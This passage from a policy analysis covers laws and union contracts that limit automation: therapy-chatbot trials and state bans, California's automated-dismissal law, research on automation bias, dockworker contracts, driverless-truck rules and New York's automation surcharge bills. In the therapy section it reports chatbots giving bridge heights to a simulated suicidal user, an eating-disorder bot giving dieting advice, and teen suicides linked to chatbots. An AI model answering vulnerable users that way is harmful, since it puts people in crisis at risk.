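The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), had encouraging results. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-written therapy dialogues, and the other 104 to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among Therabot users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent among those with anxiety. Users with either condition improved more than people on the waiting list. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate one with a human therapist.

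Comparing a treatment with a waiting list makes almost any treatment look better, because people who are waiting receive no attention and know it. The trial had no group treated by human therapists, and researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial shows that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can work better than no treatment for a few weeks. Illinois would not allow even a supervised chatbot like Therabot to be offered to the public, because it talks to clients directly.

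In a 2017 trial with a tougher comparison, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile gave 70 students either Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more among the Woebot users, but anxiety had fallen in both groups.

Other tests found dangerous mistakes. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues gave chatbots messages from imaginary users in crisis. One user had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some chatbots gave the heights of bridges. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. Researchers had tested an earlier, scripted version of Tessa with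 good results, so a successful trial of one version is little guarantee that the next will be safe.

The most serious reports concern young people who died by suicide. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes parents' testimony to a US Senate committee in September 2025. Sewell Setzer III died at 14 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI companion, and Adam Raine died at 16 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Their parents blame the companies. The order of events alone cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death, though the conversations that families have published are disturbing. Neither product was sold as therapy, so the worst reported harms involve the kind of chatbot that the Illinois act covers least clearly.

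OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have had nobody else to talk to. The US Health Resources and Services Administration estimated in 2024 that 122 million Americans, over a third of the population, lived in areas with too few mental health professionals.

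Much of the disagreement over the Illinois act is about what a chatbot replaces. Hernandez's comparison assumes that the patient could have seen a doctor. If the alternative is a long wait or no care, even a mediocre chatbot might help, as long as it reliably recognizes emergencies. The evidence seems to favour a permit scheme, under which a company could offer a chatbot for particular conditions once the chatbot had passed trials and the company had arranged human supervision. This would keep out untested products while letting people who cannot find a therapist use a good one.

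### California's rule on dismissal

California's rule reserves a much smaller task for people. State senator Jerry McNerney proposed the first version, Senate Bill 7, in 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and required advance notice of automated systems used in hiring, promotion and other decisions. In StateScoop's *California ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ would bar AI from making personnel decisions*, McNerney said predictive software could lead to people being penalized for old mistakes after they had reformed. The bill also protected independent contractors. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that this would make contractors more expensive for small businesses, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

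Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but thought the bill would require businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also objected that its limits on customer ratings might stop employers from rewarding good workers. He wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

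McNerney tried again in February 2026 with Senate Bill 947, which covered only discipline and dismissal and required notice only afterwards. The bill still let workers sue for damages and banned systems that try to predict their future behaviour, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), an employment law firm. A later draft, summarized in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information.

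Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, after further changes. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The employee must receive a written notice that names a person to contact, and the employee may ask for a description of the data the system used.

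National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software scans timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A manager opens the file, sees that the employee was on legally protected leave, and can no longer dismiss the employee based on the software's finding.

An independent investigation is no longer required, so the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that the system used to produce it. In the timecard example, a manager who looked only at the timecards would find the absences and might approve the dismissal. The broad ban on predicting behaviour is also gone, which leaves a narrower rule against predicting and punishing workers' use of their legal rights.

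The law gives employers leeway in other ways. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies" and creates no separate right for employees to sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a penalty of $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at the state's minimum wage. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. A union contract may waive the law altogether if it protects workers from algorithmic management. However, once someone shows that an automated system played a part in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

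Under the law, an employer that may not let a machine dismiss a worker may still replace that worker with a machine. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes a separate bill Newsom signed on mass layoffs caused by automation. It requires employers to state which jobs they are automating and with what kind of technology, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement," and then allows them to go ahead with the layoffs.

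### Do human reviewers correct machines?

Relins and Birks had only indirect grounds for expecting reviewers of AI-written police documents to defer to the machine, but experiments in other fields have measured how often people defer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent, so even their review was not a reliable safeguard.

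People who review a machine's decisions at work are also under time pressure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the system. If the figure is right, the doctors' review was a formality.

Reviewers do better when they have information of their own. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did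 not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the system. Besides the score, they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

That finding supports McNerney's earlier draft over the law Newsom signed. A manager who interviews witnesses may learn something that was missing from the software's inputs, while one who only rereads those inputs probably won't. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, praised the bill for requiring reviewers to gather their own evidence, but the essay appeared before the final changes. Khan also warns that a worker who approves a machine's mistake may take the blame for it, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

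Opponents of compulsory review can argue that it could make decisions worse, which is a stronger objection than the paperwork. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person tended to make the results worse. If dismissal software ever became fairer than the average manager, compulsory review could bring back the prejudices it was meant to correct. However, most of these experiments used tasks with a right answer, and there is often no right answer to whether someone deserves to lose a job.

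A human decision also has value apart from its accuracy, which was Weizenbaum's point about choosing. Even if a manager is no more accurate than the software, an employee can question the manager, appeal to a senior one and call either as a witness. But this value depends on the manager making a real choice, and a 1.2-second approval is not one. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms in the way these policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He would require government agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, a duty that California does not place on employers.

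### Other tasks that laws reserve

More states are passing laws on AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide on an app company's website, counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The lists differ partly because Utah regulates these chatbots without banning them. Rhode Island's law resembles the Illinois model in letting AI support mental health care but not replace a therapist's functions. Nevada forbids companies to present AI as capable of providing mental health care and bars it from school counselling.

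Some laws protect less than reports about them suggest. Oregon reserved the title of nurse for people, but a hospital may still automate parts of the job if it calls the software something else. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) lists Oregon among states that restricted the use of AI to replace nurses. PYMNTS's *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (2025) is closer to the statute, describing a ban on advertising AI as a licensed nurse. Illinois went further than Oregon by barring community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in a course, though a college could still greatly reduce a teacher's share of the work.

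The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices, including manipulative systems that cause significant harm, social scoring, and most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these bans aim to stop a practice rather than reserve it for people. The closest to a reserved task is the ban on predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

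The General Data Protection Regulation is a closer European parallel to California's dismissal law. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A Californian court defining "primarily relies" will similarly have to decide how much reliance is enough.

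State laws also face federal opposition. Chatlani reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws, and Fisher Phillips expected the Justice Department to sue states over rules like California's. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the outcome will depend on the courts and Congress.

Bills whose main purpose is to save jobs have had less success with governors. Bloomberg Government reports that governors in California and Colorado vetoed bills to require human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, and that California's governor also vetoed a bill to discourage automation in ports. Supporters of the driver bills also argued for them on safety grounds, so those bills were not only about jobs. Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers, made much the same case against such bans to Bloomberg Government as Andreessen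 makes about new jobs, citing New York's carriage operators and taxi drivers. Workers with enough bargaining power can win limits on automation without legislation, as dockworkers on the US East Coast did in their union contract.

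## Dockworkers' contracts against automated terminals

A union can restrict machines without legislation if its members refuse to work until employers sign a contract limiting the machines' use. A modern union contract binds every employer it covers and is enforceable in US courts, unlike the promises that the framework knitters won in 1811. The union normally promises not to strike while the contract lasts, so it uses the threat of a strike to win a rule and then relies on arbitrators and agreed penalties to enforce it.

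Dockworkers at container ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts work under a contract against automated terminals. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents them at all of these ports, from Maine to Texas. It bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations.

### The strike of 2024

The ILA won a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment in its 2018 contract, FreightWaves reported. The ban did not cover semi-automated machines, such as yard cranes that stack containers on their own, with a person handling only the trickier moves. In the next round of talks, the union said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation in any port operation, according to The Maritime Executive.

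Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days when their 2018 contract ran out at the end of September 2024. They went back to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, but the two sides still had to reach a deal on automation by 15 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and came out against port automation. The two sides settled on 8 January, and nearly 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the contract, as Schuler (2025) reported in *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos as Dockworkers Seal Landmark Labor*. The contract covers about 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

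### What the contract forbids

The full text, USMX's *Master Contract*, forbids employers to develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment before the contract expires on 30 September 2030. The prohibition is therefore a moratorium, although press reports usually call it a ban. The contract defines "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction", so an employer could argue that a crane is not fully automated if someone in an office watches it on a screen and steps in when it gets stuck.

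More specific rules cover some machines that this definition may miss. No port may use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the tall cranes that lift containers off ships. Employers may operate yard cranes remotely, but an ILA member must control the cargo's movement whenever the crane is serving a ship or truck. Each new yard crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is handling both ships and trucks at once. When the terminal is handling only ships, the number depends on local negotiation. Yard cranes already in use keep their existing staffing, so the contract did not force any employer to give up a machine it had.

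An employer who wants any other new technology must notify the union before buying it. The two sides then have 120 days to agree on staffing locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and if it can't, an arbitrator makes a final decision. The process can take seven months or more, but the union cannot veto a machine that falls short of full automation. The contract is in effect a moratorium on full automation combined with a permit scheme for other new technology.

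The contract guarantees an operator for each new yard crane at busy times but leaves most other staffing to negotiation and arbitration. The union had to drop its demand to keep semi-automation out. Employers got a way to install new machines and a promise of almost six years without a strike, in exchange for the pay rise and the staffing rules. Some accounts make the terms sound stronger than they are. Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, claimed "full protections against automation", and Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes guaranteed jobs wherever employers introduce partial automation.

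The penalties are heavy compared with those in the previous section's laws. The union can ask for an audit by an outside firm that both sides choose. If the audit finds that an employer has installed technology in breach of the contract, the employer pays $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union has the right to withhold labour. Unlike workers under California's dismissal law, the union does not depend on public officials to pursue a breach. Dockworkers are also at the terminal every day, so they would probably notice a new crane without an inspector's help.

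### The West Coast bargain of 1960

West Coast dockworkers are represented by a different union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which let machines in as early as 1960. According to FoundSF's critical history *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leader, Harry Bridges, had concluded that dockworkers could not resist new methods indefinitely, and he preferred to sell the union's consent while it was still worth something.

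The union's work rules gave it a lot to bargain with. They limited the size of loads, set the number of workers in each gang, and made dockworkers handle some cargo more than once. On some jobs, half a gang rested while the other half worked. According to ILWU Local 19's copy of *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), the union agreed to let employers change their methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring workers they didn't need, as long as they didn't put an onerous workload on individuals.

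In return, employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week if new methods reduced their work, but not if trade declined. It also paid for early retirement, which the union and employers could jointly make compulsory. Only fully registered dockworkers and clerks qualified, so casual workers, who were likely to lose work first, had no guarantee.

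The 1960 agreement is nearly the opposite of the 2025 contract. If the two sides disagreed on how many people a new method needed, a West Coast employer could use its own figure until the dispute was settled, whereas an East Coast employer today has to wait. The 1960 penalty also fell on the dockworkers instead of the employers. When dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, roughly one day's share of the employers' annual payment.

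FoundSF estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the life of the agreement, nearly seven times the size of the fund. If that estimate is right, the dockworkers settled for a small share of the savings, although they also won higher wages and job security. The trade magazine AJOT views the agreement more favorably, arguing that accepting machines helped West Coast ports grow in the 1960s while union resistance held back East and Gulf Coast ports. But trade with Asia was booming, and ships from Asia reach Los Angeles before New York, so the West Coast would probably have gained anyway.

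East Coast dockworkers did not simply refuse machines either. In November 1960 an arbitration board ordered shipping lines in New York to pay a royalty on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships and a dollar on ships largely fitted out for containers. Such royalties amount to a private tax on a labour-saving technology, collected by the trade it displaced. USMX still pays them, and part of the money supplements dockworkers' wages.

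### Are automated terminals more productive?

How much the East Coast rules hold ports back depends on how much better automated terminals perform, and the evidence for a large advantage is weak. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the ten largest US container ports. All ten used some automation, if only software to track containers, and four had automated equipment that moved cargo. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought that automation made work safer and more efficient. Others reported mixed results, including one port where the automated equipment was slower than the conventional kind. GAO relied heavily on what ports and operators told it, so the report describes their experience better than it measures the average effect of automation.

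S&P Global reported that half of those interviewed considered other supply-chain problems more pressing, such as the opening hours of nearby warehouses. Unloading ships faster achieves little if the containers then wait for trucks. Automation is more useful where land is scarce, because automated equipment lets a port fit more containers into the same space. The 2025 contract allows much of this benefit, since employers may use remotely operated cranes to pack containers more densely if they staff the cranes.

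The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that automation had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent, but that productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 per cent. An employer may still want a slower terminal if it is cheaper to run, though McKinsey found that the savings usually did not justify the investment.

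Two studies of the same pair of automated terminals, in Los Angeles and Long Beach, reached opposite conclusions. The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents West Coast employers, paid for one by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, who found that the terminals handled more cargo after automation and processed containers twice as fast. The ILWU paid for the other, by the research group Economic Roundtable, which attributed the extra cargo to the terminals' larger size and to business diverted from their neighbours, according to APM Research Lab. Economic Roundtable estimated that automation had eliminated nearly 5 per cent of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 600, according to SupplyChainBrain.

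The two studies may be compatible. If cargo moved from conventional terminals to automated ones, the automated terminals would look busy and successful even though the two ports together needed fewer workers. Each study's findings favoured its sponsor, so neither deserves much weight alone. Comparisons between ports are also weak because operators tend to automate where land or labour is expensive, and nobody can observe how the same port would have done without the machines.

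The moratorium on full automation probably costs the public little in lost productivity. It costs employers more because they forgo savings on wages, and some of those savings might have reached shippers and consumers. Most of this evidence predates recent advances in AI. If better software makes automated terminals clearly faster, the moratorium will become much more expensive.

### Human drivers for driverless trucks

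The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have sought a similar restriction from legislatures, one that would require a human driver in every heavy autonomous truck. They started from a strong position in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had for about a decade banned autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. No other state prohibited large self-driving vehicles, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). But an agency can repeal its own regulation, so the union wanted a requirement in statute.

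California's legislature twice passed a bill to require human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. The 2023 version would have required them for at least five years. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing regulation was sufficient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024 and pointed out that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas and Arizona, had already authorized tests of heavy autonomous vehicles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. One day after the legislature passed the second bill, the DMV had proposed rules to allow the trucks.

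The DMV lifted its ban on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026), sets out a staged permit scheme. A manufacturer must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, then present a detailed case that its trucks are safe, before it can apply to operate commercially. California therefore requires a human driver only in the first stage. By August the developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to hold test permits, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

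The Teamsters sued that month. They fear for more than 200,000 jobs and warn that autonomous vehicles handle unexpected situations badly, but they sued on procedural grounds. A California agency must prepare a full economic assessment of any rule expected to have an impact of more than $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and did not prepare one. The union puts the direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, according to *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* (Riquelmy). Much of that is money truck developers would spend on buildings, vehicles and staff, so the union has to argue that the rules will attract a great deal of investment to California.

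The Los Angeles Times article *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026) quotes William Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco. He called the union's complaint about haste "revisionist history", because the DMV had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. He also argued that human drivers are a poor safety standard, since some fall asleep or drive while distracted, and that autonomous freight would create jobs in maintenance and logistics. Even if the union wins, the DMV could carry out the assessment and adopt the same rules again.

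Attempts elsewhere have also had little success. A Nevada bill to require a trained human operator in commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds passed the state senate in 2025 but failed in the assembly. The Teamsters backed a Massachusetts bill the same year that would have required a safety operator in autonomous vehicles generally, according to PYMNTS's *Labor Unions Push States to Rein in Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025). According to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*, Pennsylvania's House has asked a commission to study the effects on jobs and safety and report within a year.

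The federal government has meanwhile exempted self-driving trucks from a safety rule that unintentionally required a human on board, because the driver of a stopped truck must place warning devices on the road around it. Regulators refused to waive the rule under President Biden but granted a three-month exemption in 2025. They extended it several times and in October 2026 approved a five-year exemption that lets trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Hayek (2026), in *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*, reports that Aurora had around 20 self-driving trucks on the road and was aiming for 200 driverless ones by the end of the year. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, has defended looser rules as part of a race with China.

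Unions and emergency services in California won rules for autonomous vehicles that create some work for people but don't require a driver on board. A bill Newsom signed in September 2026 governs where the vehicles' remote drivers may work and how they are licensed, and requires technicians who can attend incidents in person. The rules mostly take effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

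### Why unions could hold a port but not a road

Dockworkers can stop an employer's whole business because a terminal with an automated crane still needs people for its other work. Truck drivers can't do the same to Aurora, which can run a driverless truck without them. The Teamsters could perhaps win a contract clause from a trucking company whose drivers they represent, but customers could then switch to a driverless rival. Most American truck drivers do not belong to a union.

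The ILA's contract also covers the whole coast, so Savannah cannot take business from New York by installing fully automated equipment. The port employers thus avoid the undercutting that defeated the Nottingham hosiers' agreement. California's ban on driverless trucks, by contrast, applied only within the state, and developers tested in Texas and elsewhere. By the time the DMV reconsidered, the technology was already in commercial use, and the ban mainly determined where it would operate next.

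Automation is also worth more to trucking companies than to port employers. Automated terminals have been a doubtful investment, so port employers gave up relatively little by agreeing to limit them. A driverless truck saves the driver's wages and can keep going when a person would have to stop. Federal rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel before a long break. Aurora has demonstrated a driverless run of 1,000 miles, which is farther than a lone driver could legally go in one shift. The threshing machine and the shearing frame fit the same pattern.

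The Teamsters, unlike the dockworkers, also needed a politician's signature. Governor Newsom could block the truck bills by himself even though the legislature had passed them twice. There is a democratic argument for letting a governor decide, because he answers to consumers and other road users as well as to drivers. Nobody in the port talks represented the shops and factories that depend on imports. Neither a veto nor a contract guarantees anything to workers who lose their jobs, though the West Coast agreement of 1960 did pay some of them.

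The ILA's power depends on employers needing its members, which may be why it fought so hard over full automation. A strike would do little harm to a terminal that could run without dockworkers, so a union that allowed such terminals would lose its means of enforcing later rules. The ILWU is already in a weaker position. Its contract accepts "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals", as quoted by the PMA, and forbids the union from interfering with labour-saving devices. In 2023 it negotiated a set number of mechanics for automated terminals but had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions, according to S&P Global. The ILA will have to defend its restrictions again when its contract expires in 2030.

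## New York's proposal to license and charge for automation

New York shipping lines began paying a royalty in 1960 on containers, a labour-saving technology in one industry. In May 2024 two New York state senators, Michelle Hinchey and Kristen Gonzalez, proposed a charge on automation in almost every industry. *Senators Hinchey, Gonzalez Introduce The Workforce Stabilization Act* (2024), a statement from Hinchey's office, announced their bill. Unlike laws that reserve a task for people, the bill would let employers automate any task. Larger employers would have to study the effects of AI before using it, and pay extra tax if automation displaced many of their workers.

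### What the bill would require

The current version, the New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), forbids businesses with more than 100 employees from using any AI until they complete an impact assessment. The employer must describe what the AI is for, how well it works, how its developers designed and trained it, and what personal data it needs. It must also estimate how many employees AI has already displaced and how many more it will displace or otherwise affect. The employer must submit the assessment to the state's labor department at least 30 days before it starts using the system, and repeat the assessment every two years and before any material change that could alter the system's effects.

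The bill requires employers to notify the department and wait 30 days before using AI, but it gives the department no power to refuse. An employer could forecast 5,000 job losses and still go ahead after the wait. This is much weaker than a permit scheme, though Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* describes the bill as making employers "apply for permission" to use AI.

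Complying could still take a lot of work. The bill doesn't define AI or exempt minor uses, so a company might have to assess its spam filter. Most employers also buy their AI from developers who keep their training data secret and update their models often. These employers could not fully describe the training data, and might need a new assessment after each significant update.

The tax, which the bill calls a worker displacement surcharge, applies once a company has dismissed a certain number of employees, or substantially cut their hours, because of automation:

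| Employees | Displaced employees that trigger the surcharge |
|---|---|
| 100 to 250 | 25 |
| 251 to 500 | 50 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,001 or more | 250 |

A company that reaches its threshold pays a surcharge of 2 per cent on its "business income base", roughly the profit that the state attributes to business in New York. Most corporations already pay 6.5 or 7.25 per cent on that base. The surcharge applies to any system that uses algorithms or robotic hardware to "automate, support, or replace human labor", which covers far more than AI.

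The surcharge depends little on how many people lose work. A large company with $50 million of taxable profit that displaced 250 people would pay $1 million, or $4,000 for each of them. A bank with $5 billion of taxable profit would pay $400,000 each for the same number, and a company making a loss would pay nothing. A large company would owe the full surcharge once it displaced 250 people, and the amount would not rise if it displaced more. A company planning 300 layoffs would therefore have a strong reason to stop at 249, but one planning 2,000 would have no reason to stop at 1,500. The bill also doesn't specify the period over which to count displaced workers or whether they have to work in New York.

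A second surcharge, also of 2 per cent, applies to corporations that use AI for "data mining", which the bill defines so broadly that searching a customer database would probably count. A company would owe this surcharge even if it had never dismissed anyone, so it gives employers no reason to keep workers.

Companies can apply for a waiver from the displacement surcharge if they face a labour shortage, need the technology to produce farm goods, or are small businesses that need it to survive. The small-business waiver would cover almost no companies, because state law counts a business as small if it has up to 100 employees and the surcharge applies only to those with at least 100. The revenue would go to retraining, workforce programmes or the unemployment insurance fund, but the bill doesn't guarantee displaced workers a payment.

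### How the tax became a survey

The sponsors had already softened the bill once by raising its thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5429A* shows that the Assembly version originally set the threshold at more than fifteen displaced employees, whatever the company's size. Even after the change, the bill did not advance much. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the Assembly version's last action as its referral to the labor committee on 7 January 2026, and LegiList's *S 1854* shows the Senate version in committee on the same date.

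In June 2026 the legislature instead passed another Hinchey bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which does not include a tax. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) sets out its terms. Businesses with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded companies of any size, would report to the labor department every March. They would estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, whose hours had changed, and how many positions they had left unfilled. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $500 a day.

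Hinchey said people kept asking where the tax revenue would go. "We didn't have a clean enough answer, so we took that piece out," she told National Law Review. Her earlier bill named retraining and unemployment insurance as uses for the money, but didn't specify how much each would get or how the money would reach displaced workers. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked with her on the revisions, objected to the tax itself, arguing that companies should not be penalized for adopting technology that makes them more productive.

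Unions including the Teamsters have urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill. A New York State Senate press release, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), describes the bill as a starting point and says its data would show where AI is displacing workers and where the state should pay for training. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide. Her commission on AI and work is also preparing recommendations (Browne, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026).

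### Bill de Blasio's federal agency

In 2019, five years before Hinchey's first bill, Bill de Blasio proposed a real permit scheme for automation. De Blasio, then mayor of New York City and a candidate for president, called for a Federal Automation and Worker Protection Agency. The Daily Economy's *The Worst Regulation Ever Proposed*, a hostile account, quotes the plan at length. Any company that wanted to increase automation in a way that would displace workers would need the agency's approval. To get it, the company would have to offer those workers new jobs at equal pay, or severance based on how long they had worked there.

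De Blasio also wanted large companies that eliminated jobs without providing adequate replacements to pay five years of payroll taxes up front for each job eliminated. This charge would rise with the number of jobs lost and the workers' pay, so it would target job losses better than New York's surcharge. The revenue would fund infrastructure and new jobs in fields such as health care, and the plan would guarantee displaced workers these new jobs at similar salaries. De Blasio dropped out of the race that month, and Congress never created the agency.

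### Why charge for automation instead of banning it

Suppose a worker costs a firm $30 an hour, and the best other job she could get pays $20. The $10 difference might come from a union contract, or from skills useful only to this employer. A machine that does her work for $27 an hour saves the firm $3 an hour, so the firm buys it. But the worker loses $10 an hour, so together they are $7 worse off, because the machine costs $27 and frees up labour worth only $20 elsewhere.

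Now suppose the machine costs $10 an hour. The firm saves $20, the worker still loses $10, and society gains $10. A ban on automation would prevent the $7 loss from the expensive machine but also the $10 gain from the cheap one.

A charge of $10 for each hour of work automated would stop only the expensive machine. It would now cost the firm $37, more than the worker does. The cheap machine would cost $20 and would still be worth buying, and the state would collect exactly enough to make up the worker's loss. If one firm is considering each machine, the results per hour are:

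| Rule | $27 machine | $10 machine | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −$7 | +$10 | +$3 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 charge | $0 | +$10 | +$10 |

With this mix of machines, a ban is worse than no rule at all. If there were two expensive machines for every cheap one, unrestricted automation would lose $4 and the ban would be better. In both cases, a well-set charge is better than either a ban or no rule.

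De Blasio's tax would have come fairly close. A full-time worker on $30 an hour earns about $60,000 a year, and US payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare take 15.3 per cent of that, half from the employer and half from the worker. Five years of those taxes come to $45,900, or about $4.60 for each hour of work the machine replaces over that time. That would be enough to stop the firm from buying the $27-an-hour machine. If he meant only the employer's half, the charge would be about $2.30 an hour and the firm would still buy the machine.

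The example depends on several assumptions that can fail. One is that the extra $10 is a bonus for the worker. If the extra pay compensates her for dangerous or unpleasant work, she loses nothing by moving to the $20 job, and the $27 machine benefits everyone. Another is that she finds the other job at once. While she is out of work her time earns nothing, so even the $10 machine costs society $10 an hour if we ignore the value of her free time. The example also leaves out that expensive machines often become cheap because early customers pay for the improvements. A charge that stops the $27 machine today might therefore delay the $10 one.

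### How large a charge do economic models support?

Economists have traditionally held that governments should not tax machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government that wants to help poorer people should tax incomes or purchases and leave firms to choose the cheapest way to produce things. Taxing machines makes production more wasteful, which leaves less to share out. Economists who support a charge on automation argue that at least one of those conditions does not hold.

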